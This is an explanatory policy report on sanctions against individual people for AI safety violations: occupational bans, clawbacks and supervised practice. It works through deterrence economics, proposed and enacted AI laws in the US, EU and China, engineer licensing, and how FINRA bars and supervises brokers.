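# Occupational bans, clawbacks and supervised practice as sanctions for AI safety violations

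## What sanctions on individuals are and how they reduce harm

Sanctions on individuals penalize a person, rather than the company that employs them, for breaking a legal duty or a binding rule. Many are much less severe than prison. A regulator can ban a broker from the securities industry, an employer can take back an executive's bonus, and a medical board can allow a doctor to practise only under a colleague's supervision. These sanctions matter for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, partly because some AI bills provide for fines on the company and prison for the person, with no penalties in between.

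Suppose a manager at an AI company must run a safety test before releasing a new model. The test takes six weeks, but the launch is in two weeks and the manager's bonus depends on meeting that date, so the manager skips the test. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, the manager has committed a safety violation, which is a breach of a legal duty or binding company rule meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system. Six sanctions less severe than prison could apply.

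| Tool | What it takes away | Who usually imposes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar (occupational ban) | Permission to work in an industry or a type of role | A regulator, a court or an industry's own disciplinary body | A fixed term or life |
| Debarment | Access to government contracts, grants or a regulated approval process, for a person or a firm | The government agency in charge | Usually a term of years, sometimes for good |
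| Suspension | The same permission or access, for a short time | The same bodies, or the employer | Days to a year or two, or until an investigation ends |
| Supervised practice | Freedom to work unwatched: a named person monitors the work and reports on it | A licensing board or regulator | A fixed term, or until the board lifts the condition |
| Clawback | Pay already received (cancelling pay promised but not yet paid is malus) | The employer, by contract or because the law requires it; sometimes a court | A single recovery, covering pay from a set period |
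| Personal fine | The person's own money | A regulator or a court | A single payment |

These sanctions can prevent violations in two ways. Deterrence makes the person punished, or others, afraid of being sanctioned. Incapacitation removes a person's opportunity to commit violations. Clawbacks and fines can only deter. An occupational ban can do both, and so can supervised practice, which limits the opportunity while leaving the person in the job.

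### Deterrence

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person offends when the expected utility of the offence exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the offender's income from the offence, f for the punishment converted into money, p for the chance of being caught and punished, and U for the person's utility function, which captures the attitude to risk. The expected utility of offending is then

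p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this reduces to a comparison of two sums. The sanction deters when

p × L > G,

where G is the gain from the violation and L is everything the person loses if caught.

Suppose the manager's bonus is $4 million and the only sanction is a clawback of that bonus. The expected loss is then $4 million times p, the chance of detection, so the manager expects to profit from the violation unless detection is certain. Even with certain detection, the manager ends up no worse off than a colleague who ran the test and missed the date.

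If the sanction also includes a five-year bar, and the manager earns $2 million a year more inside the industry than in the best job outside it, the bar costs the manager $10 million. The total loss is then $14 million, and the break-even chance of detection falls to 4/14, or about 29%. Dismissal would deter far less, mostly because the manager could still work for a rival. A manager who needs three months to find an equally good post there loses about $0.5 million, which together with the clawback puts the break-even chance at 89%.

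This arithmetic leaves out several factors. If exposure also damages the manager's reputation and costs them a further $6 million in later opportunities, the break-even chance drops to 20%. If future losses are discounted at 10% a year and the case takes three years to conclude, the same clawback and bar amount to a loss of only about $8.7 million, valued on launch day, and the break-even chance rises to 46%. If the employer insures the manager by reimbursing the clawback, only the $10 million bar remains and the break-even chance is 40%. Overconfidence is harder to quantify because the manager acts on their own estimate of p. Someone who puts the risk of detection at 10% when it is really 40% expects to lose $1.4 million and skips the test.

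A regulator can raise either the probability of a sanction or its size. In Becker's model, raising the probability deters more than raising the size by the same percentage if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it. Becker cited evidence on seven felonies across US states, which suggested that probability had the stronger effect. Those felonies included burglary and car theft, so the finding is weak evidence about well-paid managers.

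Making penalties harsher also costs less than improving detection, which requires inspectors and investigators, and governments have often combined harsh penalties with a low chance of capture. Becker recognized that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is severe. If no tribunal will order a lifetime bar, the probability of that punishment, p, is zero. The sanctions also affect society differently, since a fine or clawback only transfers money, whereas a bar deprives society of any useful work the person would have done in the job.

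### Incapacitation

A bar can prevent violations even if it frightens nobody. The number it prevents is roughly

violations avoided = r × T × s,

where r is the person's expected number of violations per year, T is the number of years barred, and s is the share of those violations that neither move elsewhere with the person nor recur under a replacement. If the manager would have skipped a required test once every two years, a five-year bar removes 2.5 expected violations from that desk. If s is 0.4, it prevents one.

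The result depends heavily on s, which is the hardest term to estimate. Displacement lowers s, because the person or the harmful work moves somewhere the sanction does not reach. Replacement also lowers it. The economist Isaac Ehrlich made this point about car thieves, arguing that when some are locked up, others may come forward to meet the demand for stolen cars. If the manager skipped the test out of personal carelessness, a successor will probably do better and s is high. If the successor has the same bonus and the same impossible deadline, s may be close to zero.

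One large advantage of incapacitation over deterrence is that it yields some benefit however low the chance of punishment, while deterrence works only if that chance is high enough. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed this in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (2014). In his model, people live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. An offender gains 10 from a crime and loses 20 from each period in prison. When the chance of capture is at least 50%, the threat of prison deters everyone. Between 20% and 50%, it deters only the young, who face a sentence of two periods. Below 20%, it deters no one.

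Prison may still be worthwhile below that line. Suppose each period in prison costs the state 5, and a two-period sentence, with a total cost of 50 including the prisoner's suffering, prevents one later crime. The sentence is worth imposing if that crime would do harm of 100, which makes the crime's net social cost 90, but not if the harm is only 40, which makes it 30. An occupational bar should pass this kind of test more easily because it needs no guards or cells. But it prevents reoffending less reliably, since the barred person can still work elsewhere.

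### Why a fine on the company may not reach the manager

Fining a company often isn't enough to deter its employees, even though the fine gives the company a reason to discipline whoever caused the loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) explained why in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. The worst a company can usually do to an employee is dismiss them, which hurts little if they can easily find another job. The company can sue, but only for assets it can find. It may also be unable to tell whom to blame, because the employee hid the act or a whole team took part in the decision.

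Their numerical example concerns a worker who can cause an accident costing $500,000. Taking care costs the worker $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which lowers the expected harm by $15,000, far more than the care costs. The company pays for all the harm and withholds the worker's entire wage after an accident. To attract a careful worker, who must average $30,000 after the cost of care, it has to offer about $32,300. At that wage a careless worker expects about $31,000, roughly $1,000 more than a careful one.

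Then the state adds a $100,000 fine on the worker after any accident. The company must raise the wage to $33,333 to cover the risk, but a careless worker now expects only $28,000, so the worker takes care. The company also benefits, because rarer accidents reduce its expected cost per unit of output from $50,000 to $38,000. The example assumes the state can extract money that the employer cannot. Polinsky and Shavell thought this realistic because the state can jail people who don't pay their fines.

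A bigger company fine therefore adds little once the company pays for the full harm, because the company has mostly run out of ways to influence the employee. The main exception is higher pay. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, Shavell (1997) described a nuclear plant operator who earns $50,000 and could cause hundreds of millions of dollars in injuries. The plant's owner might pay $70,000 so that the operator has more to lose. Large grants of unvested shares at an AI company could have a similar effect. Shavell nevertheless advised against setting damages above the harm to raise pay in this way, because courts rarely have the information to choose the figure and other staff would take excessive precautions.

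Polinsky and Shavell would even let employees buy insurance against their liability, or let the company reimburse them, as long as the employee's liability and the company's together equal the harm. The employee and the company would then have reason to weigh the protection that insurance gives the employee against the chance that the employee takes less care. This condition fails in a catastrophe, because the company and the employee together could not pay for the harm.

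### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party judgment proof when it cannot pay the full amount it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why such parties take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile, take too little care, and have less reason to insure. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since losing everything is the worst that can happen. If that person bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards $70,000 of liability that they could never have paid themselves.

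Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applied the argument to AI. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no AI company could cover damage on that scale. Competition also discourages spending on safety, because a company that spends more risks losing ground to rivals that do not. Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot, in proportion to how risky each of them is, so that they have a reason to watch one another. This would put more money at stake across the industry, but it would not by itself change what a manager with a launch date to meet stands to lose.

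The older remedies also have gaps. Compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe how careful the insured party is, but can reduce it if they cannot. Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that minimum asset rules may exclude parties that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile. Direct safety regulation avoids both problems, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the regulator's rules.

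Sanctions on individuals cannot make anyone pay for a catastrophe either. They can still deter, because the loss only has to exceed the manager's $4 million gain, not match the harm. How well they deter depends largely on what triggers them. Suppose one skipped test in a thousand leads to disaster, and investigators act only after disasters. The expected loss from the $14 million package is then $14,000, and no manager would give up a $4 million bonus to avoid that. If inspectors instead check test records and catch three skipped tests in ten, the expected loss rises to $4.2 million, which is more than the bonus.

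### Degrees of culpability

A sanction that does not require harm to have occurred needs some other test of who deserves it. Polinsky and Shavell favoured punishing employees only when their care falls below a set standard. Employees who meet the standard then face no sanction, which gives them a stronger incentive to take care than a penalty for every accident would. However, employees who fear being wrongly found below the standard may take wasteful precautions or avoid useful work.

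This report divides culpability, the degree of fault, into four levels. The upper three draw on the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US criminal law.

- Honest error: the manager runs the test with proper care and misreads an ambiguous result.
- Negligence: the manager never checks whether the new model needs the test. The manager is unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and the lapse is a gross one.
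- Recklessness: the manager suspects that the model may be dangerous and ships it without finding out, consciously disregarding the risk.
- Deliberate deception: the manager knows that the rules require the test, skips it and records a pass.

The *Model Penal Code* divides the top level of culpability in two. A person acts purposely when they consciously aim at a result, and knowingly when they are practically certain of it. A knowing breach belongs in this top level even if nobody lied about it. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists also counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. A manager who leaves a results file unopened because it very probably records a failure may therefore count as knowing about the failure.

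Different fields set different thresholds for punishment. The US federal regulations on research misconduct (eCFR) require that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so negligence is not enough. The definition of misconduct also excludes honest error, which accused people sometimes plead. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises institutions to test the plea by asking whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether other researchers could easily have made it, whether it is isolated or part of a pattern, and whether the person took reasonable steps to correct it. If there are many errors, institutions can also check whether most of them pushed the data towards the hypothesis. An investigator at an AI company could similarly count how many of a manager's mistakes helped meet the launch date.

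## What AI laws and proposals provide for individuals

The main AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union punish companies, and none provides for banning a person from AI work. Two bills in the US Congress would send some people to prison, but neither includes an occupational ban, a suspension or a clawback. China bans individuals from certain posts for hacking and for mishandling personal data, but not for hiding safety test results.

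### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places more duties on larger ones. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at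 least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate.

A developer that breaks these duties would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Suppose a manager skips a safety test that the company's framework requires, and the breach lasts six weeks. The manager would owe nothing, but the US attorney general could seek up to $42 million from the company, which is less than 1% of a very large developer's revenue over three years.

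The bill also forbids a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report that accompanies a new model, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. US courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the employer, so a manager who falsifies a result could make the company liable without becoming liable under the bill. General criminal law fills part of this gap. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can already go to prison for up to five years, and the bill would require developers to send several kinds of report to the Commerce Department. It would be harder to prosecute a manager who kept a bad result in an internal file.

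Individuals face penalties under the bill only after the Secretary of Commerce has issued an emergency order. The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding of danger.

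An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and joins them in the suspended work. Anyone bound by the order who violates it would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and the government would not have to prove intent. A wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The same offence covers anyone who wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, such as an executive who orders an engineer to restart a suspended training run.

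The daily fine soon exceeds what an individual can pay. For a manager with $12 million in assets, this happens by the second day, after which only prison can deter further violations.

A more serious weakness is that the bill's personal penalties apply only to open defiance of the government, not to deception that keeps it from acting. The government must know about a danger before it can issue an emergency order, so a manager who conceals an alarming test result makes an order less likely and risks none of its penalties while the concealment works. If the result later comes out, the order applies only to what people do from then on.

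The bill does require named individuals to certify outside audits and assessments. The lead auditor must sign the annual audit to certify its results. The verification organization's lead assessment partner must certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations. The annual audit must also examine how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff who implement its framework.

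A regulator would need this kind of record to discipline individuals. Britain's financial regulators approve named senior managers at banks and can sanction them personally. The FRONTIER Act attaches no personal penalty to the signatures. A verification organization could lose its licence over a false certificate, but the partner who signed it could move to a competitor and sign reports there. The organization would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim shows by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

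One clause comes close to an individual bar. An emergency order may restrict work on a model "by or with respect to particular persons", so the secretary could apparently tell a developer to keep a certain engineer away from it. The restriction would cover only that model, so the engineer could immediately start work on another. It would also end with the order, and it would depend on the danger from the model rather than on anything the engineer had done.

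### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much harsher bill on 23 September 2026. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who violates or tries to get around the pause or the prohibition would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.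 Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

The maximum sentence is twice that of the FRONTIER Act, and the government would not have to issue an order first. This closes the gap that protects a manager who conceals a dangerous result, at least if the model turns out to be a prohibited one. Proof would be difficult, however, because engineers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and under the words "can easily be modified" a jury would have to judge abilities that the model did not yet have. Sanders and Casar's summary leaves open whether prosecutors would have to show that the engineer knew the model would cross the line. Without that requirement, an honest error could carry the same maximum sentence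 as deliberate deception. Requiring proof of knowledge might make convictions rare, and juries that balk at severe penalties, as Becker notes, would make them rarer.

Dissolving a company would punish thousands of employees who had no part in the violation, while those who took part but escaped conviction could join a rival or start a new company. A bar on individuals would prevent that, at least within the country, but the summary does not include one.

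### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company. SB 53 also bars retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers. This protection makes it more likely that someone will expose a manager who skips a safety test, but it adds no penalty for the manager.

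New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill would have allowed ten times those amounts.

The EU AI Act sets larger fines. A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, the limits are 7% and €35 million. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, so someone who releases a model on their own could in principle face such a fine, but an employee who works on a company's model is not its provider.

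| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for violating an emergency order | $10 million per day for violating an emergency order; 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed | Forced dissolution | 20 years in prison |
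| California's SB 53 | Enacted | $1 million per violation | No penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Enacted | For general-purpose models, 3% of turnover or €15 million | No penalty |

California has since laid some groundwork for disciplining independent AI evaluators and auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state frameworks for certifying the evaluators and registering the auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A state that keeps a register can in principle strike people or firms off it, but it cannot do this to the staff of an AI company, who need no registration to work there.

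Federal law may override some of these state rules. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that the federal bill is meant to override. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce criminal laws that apply to everyone. A state law that licensed or barred individual engineers might also survive, though courts would have to decide. The bill defines a developer as an entity that builds, trains or owns a model, and an employee does not obviously fit that definition.

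### Prospects in Congress

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

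Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of future AI legislation is unclear. Cappelletti thought the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its chances may now be somewhat better, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could still veto it.

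Other proposals from the autumn also place duties on companies. In September, senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated in October would have outside evaluators assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could then ask a court to block a model. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September commits their companies to internal controls and external auditors. Lau and colleagues mention no penalty for individuals in their accounts of the draft and the accord.

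Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This would be a ban on AI work, but it would apply to a company rather than an individual.

### Chinese bans on individuals

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets out two occupational bans in Article 63 of its original text. They apply to people who break into networks, disrupt them or steal their data, and to people who knowingly supply tools or help for such acts. Someone who receives an administrative penalty from the police for this conduct may not work in network security management or key network operations posts for five years. A criminal punishment makes the ban permanent.

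The ban follows automatically from the penalty, so no official has to decide whether the person is still dangerous. This makes the sanction predictable but crude, because a teenager convicted of selling one hacking tool can receive the same lifetime exclusion as a convicted professional thief.

Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added two articles early in the law and renumbered those that follow. They also raised some fines tenfold or more, as the Library of Congress's *China* (2026) explains. An operator of critical infrastructure that neglects its security duties with especially grave consequences can now be fined RMB 10 million (about $1.43 million), up from RMB 1 million. Chinese authorities could previously freeze the assets of foreign individuals and organizations that attacked critical infrastructure with grave consequences, and they can now do so for any activity that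 endangers China's cybersecurity and has such consequences. A new article on AI provides for state support for basic research, training data and computing power.

Article 66 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is closer to what a regulator of AI companies might want, because it covers managers whose company breaks the rules. In ordinary cases, if the company refuses to correct a violation, the people directly responsible face fines of RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000. In grave cases, the fines are RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million, and the authorities may also bar those people from serving as directors, supervisors, senior managers or personal information protection officers "for a certain period". The company can be fined up to RMB 50 million or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

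This ban is discretionary, and the article sets no maximum length. It removes a person from positions of authority but not from the industry, so a disqualified executive could stay on as an engineer or adviser. That may be enough for a manager who skips tests to meet launch dates, since they would lose the power to decide when to launch, but it would do little about an engineer who falsifies results.

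The best-known case under these laws suggests that regulators may be content with fines. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8.026 billion, about $1.2 billion, for violations that included illegally collecting personal information. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, RMB 1 million each, the most that Article 66 allows. It announced no ban on either of them. Article 66 also allows disqualification, which was the more serious penalty because a fine of roughly $150,000 is unlikely to trouble the head of a company that size.

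Neither Chinese law would clearly apply to the manager who hides a dangerous capability test, because the manager has not attacked a network and the test may not involve personal data. The laws do show that a government can impose occupational bans on individuals for a company's technology violation, so prison need not be the only way to punish them.

### Personal liability for executives

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies, argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) that AI executives should face personal consequences. Executives can earn billions from decisions that endanger the public, while any penalty falls on the company and may be a small share of its turnover. AI executives can already be held personally responsible for misstating revenue to investors, and Tsetis sees no good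 reason to treat safety more leniently than financial reporting.

The argument draws on Tsetis's years of running a company whose products people swallowed. Tsetis recalls that personal liability led them to look for risks that no checklist mentioned, insist on hearing about problems early and accept delays when money was at stake. This is one founder's recollection, not a measurement of liability's effects. Tsetis also discloses investments in Anthropic and xAI, which could be a reason to oppose or favor stricter rules, since such rules might burden those companies or, as Tsetis argues, win them the public's trust.

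Tsetis would punish executives only for releasing a system they know poses serious risks, underfunding safety teams, ignoring those teams' warnings, or hiding problems from regulators and the public. Tsetis leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

US food and drug law is stricter than this in one respect, because executives can be convicted of violations they did not intend. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. The government had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation.

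Liability based on knowledge can reward ignorance. An executive punished only for known risks has a reason to discourage staff from putting bad news in writing, the opposite of the early warning that Tsetis remembers. The *Model Penal Code*'s rule on people who are aware of a high probability that a fact exists helps with an executive who leaves an alarming file unopened, but less with one who has arranged never to receive it. The *Park* rule removes the advantage of ignorance, but it can punish an executive who did nothing unreasonable, and courts would probably accept it only with modest penalties.

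Underfunding is the hardest of the four triggers to apply. Investigators can check whether a report is false, but to show that a safety team had too little money, they need some idea of how much was enough. Ignored warnings leave better evidence. Lau and colleagues recount a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying launches. Even if an investigation confirmed such a report, the executives would owe nothing under SB 53, and nothing under the FRONTIER Act unless they had also violated an emergency order.

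### Licensing AI engineers

A different approach is to require engineers to hold a licence before they can build commercial AI products, as Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024). Engineers would develop technical standards for each field of use and police one another's conduct, much as doctors do. Sharma aims to move control over design decisions from companies to engineers, so that they address safety before a product exists rather than after it has hurt someone.

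A licence would give engineers a reason to refuse to sign off on an untested model, and some power to make the company accept the refusal. Today the company can replace an engineer who refuses. If every qualified replacement would also risk losing a licence by signing, the company would have to run the test. In the incapacitation formula, licensing would raise *s*, the share of prevented violations that do not recur under a successor.

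Professional discipline usually comes with malpractice liability, which depends on whether the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the same profession. In medicine, courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice define that standard. This works when a profession has settled habits that are mostly good, but frontier AI has few such habits. If every laboratory shortens its tests before a launch, a malpractice claim against an engineer who does the same would fail, because the engineer has met the customary standard. Sharma's technical standards would therefore have to come before licensing, since the licence would otherwise protect existing industry practice even when it is poor.

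It is also unclear who should hold the licence. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and the decision to release it often belongs to an executive who has written no code. A scheme limited to engineers would miss that executive. One that covered everybody involved would be expensive and would keep out capable people who learned the work informally. Existing companies might welcome that, because it would make hiring harder for new competitors. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, an engineer who lost their licence could keep working abroad.

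Software engineers have already debated licensing. Texas began to license them in 1998. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computing professionals, opposed licensing because it considered the step premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. Supporters continued their efforts, and in 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing exams for US engineers, introduced one in software engineering. Over five sittings, 81 candidates took it. The council discontinued the exam after April 2019.

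The low turnout reflects the licence's limited legal value more than the quality of the exam. US states generally require an engineering licence for people who offer engineering services to the public, but many states exempt employees who work on their company's own products. Most programmers could therefore do the same job for the same pay without a licence, so losing one would have done them little harm. An optional AI licence would have the same weakness. For revocation to work as a sanction, the law would have to require a licence for specified work, such as approving the release of a frontier model, and penalise companies that let unlicensed people do it.

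## Brokers barred by FINRA

US securities law already has the two features an AI licence would need. People must register before selling stocks and bonds to the public, and brokerage firms may not employ anyone who has lost the right to register. Congress left most of the daily policing to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them for life. FINRA also publishes their job histories and disciplinary records, so economists can trace what happens to brokers after misconduct.

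### What a bar forbids

FINRA is a non-profit organization funded mainly by fees from the firms it regulates. It oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Federal law requires these firms to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, according to *Challenging FINRA's Authority*, a commentary by the law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

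Brokers register through an employer after passing exams. Once FINRA bars someone, no member firm may employ them in any capacity, even as a clerk, or pay them commissions they would have earned after the bar began. A dismissed broker can apply to thousands of other firms, but a barred one has to leave the business. This is a heavy loss for someone whose skills and client list are worth little outside brokerage, but a lighter one for someone who can sell insurance to the same clients, because FINRA has no authority over insurance.

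In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld sanctions on a firm owner who had never registered with FINRA, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). The law firm Nutter (2026) explains that securities law lets FINRA discipline anyone who controls a member firm, as this owner did. A similar provision would let an AI licensing scheme cover executives as well as engineers.

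### From complaint to public record

FINRA learns of possible misconduct from customers, from its own examinations and from employers, who must report within 30 days why a broker left. In 2025 it conducted 970 risk-based examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations into specific concerns.

FINRA has no power to subpoena witnesses, but its Rule 8210 obliges brokers to hand over documents and answer questions. FINRA can end a broker's career by barring them for refusing, without proving what they were hiding, so concealment is a poor strategy. GRIP's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2025/25* (2025) lists two bars from a single week in mid-2025 for allegedly failing or refusing to provide information.

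Most brokers settle by signing a letter that accepts the sanction, usually without admitting or denying the findings. Otherwise, FINRA's enforcement department files a complaint, and a panel hears the case. A professional hearing officer chairs the panel, which normally includes two members who have worked in the industry. The department must show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

One such complaint accused a supervisor of failing to oversee a firm's cash management business properly. The case number dates from 2023, and FINRA scheduled the hearing for June 2026. Two months before the hearing date, the supervisor asked for a jury trial and for dismissal on constitutional grounds. The hearing officer rejected both requests in FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026).

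A panel that finds a violation consults the *Sanction Guidelines*, FINRA's handbook of recommended penalties. It gives a range of penalties for each type of violation and lists factors that make a case more or less serious. These include whether the broker acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently, and whether they had a disciplinary record, tried to conceal the conduct, or admitted it before anyone found out. Stealing a customer's money normally leads to a bar, whatever the amount. The handbook recommends suspensions of no more than two years, on the reasoning that anyone who deserves longer should probably leave the industry.

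Panels can also combine milder sanctions. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) reports that the regulator fined the Salt Lake City brokerage Wilson-Davis $490,000. It also fined one executive $25,000, suspended him from supervisory roles for six months and required him to pass the qualifying exams for those roles again. A regulator might want a similar combination for a manager who has used authority badly but can still do useful work.

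A broker who loses before a FINRA panel can appeal first to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. These appeals sometimes succeed. The SEC's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and Reissuing Previous Opinion and Order* (2026) describes an appeal by a North Carolina brokerage and one of its executives. The SEC upheld findings that they had supervised email storage poorly and failed to keep 16 emails, but it set aside FINRA's other findings against them. The SEC also threw out a lifetime bar on the founder of Scottsdale Capital Advisors, a result that the firm's lawyers called "extremely rare", according to The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*.

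Courts have upheld lifetime bars over small sums. FINRA barred John Saad, a broker, for claiming about $1,100 in false business expenses in 2006. A federal appeals court twice sent the case back to the SEC for further explanation before it accepted the bar in 2020. The SEC had to justify the bar as protection for investors, so its legal basis is more incapacitation than punishment.

Long cases weaken deterrence by delaying the penalty. FINRA's (2026) disciplinary notices for April include one-year suspensions that began that month in a case with a 2013 case number. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a $10 million loss that begins 13 years from now has a present value of about $2.9 million.

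The outcome then appears on BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker's past employers, customer disputes, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing and disciplinary record. Brokers have few ways to remove an entry. In *McBride v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), a broker with five customer complaints since 2008 sued to have them deleted. The judge dismissed the case because no federal law authorizes such a suit, which leaves FINRA's arbitration process as the main route.

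### The way back after disqualification

Federal securities law treats a barred broker as "statutorily disqualified", a status it also gives to people with a recent felony conviction, certain misdemeanour convictions or court orders against them. A disqualified person can work in brokerage only if a firm sponsors them and FINRA approves.

A firm that wants to employ a disqualified person files an eligibility application describing the job, the person's history and how it will supervise them. FINRA considers whether employing the person would create an unreasonable risk to investors or the market. It can deny the application, and the SEC can review the denial. In October 2022, FINRA refused to let Alpine Securities, a brokerage with serious disciplinary problems of its own, hire a disqualified salesperson. The firm and the salesperson asked the SEC to review the refusal, but the SEC dismissed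 the proceeding four months later (*Order Dismissing Review Proceeding*, 2023).

If FINRA approves, the person works under heightened supervision. A typical plan names one supervisor, often someone in the same office with a clean record. The supervisor reviews the person's trades and correspondence, handles any complaints and keeps separate records for FINRA's inspectors. The plan may also forbid the person to trade in customers' accounts without asking them first. Medical boards supervise some doctors in a similar way.

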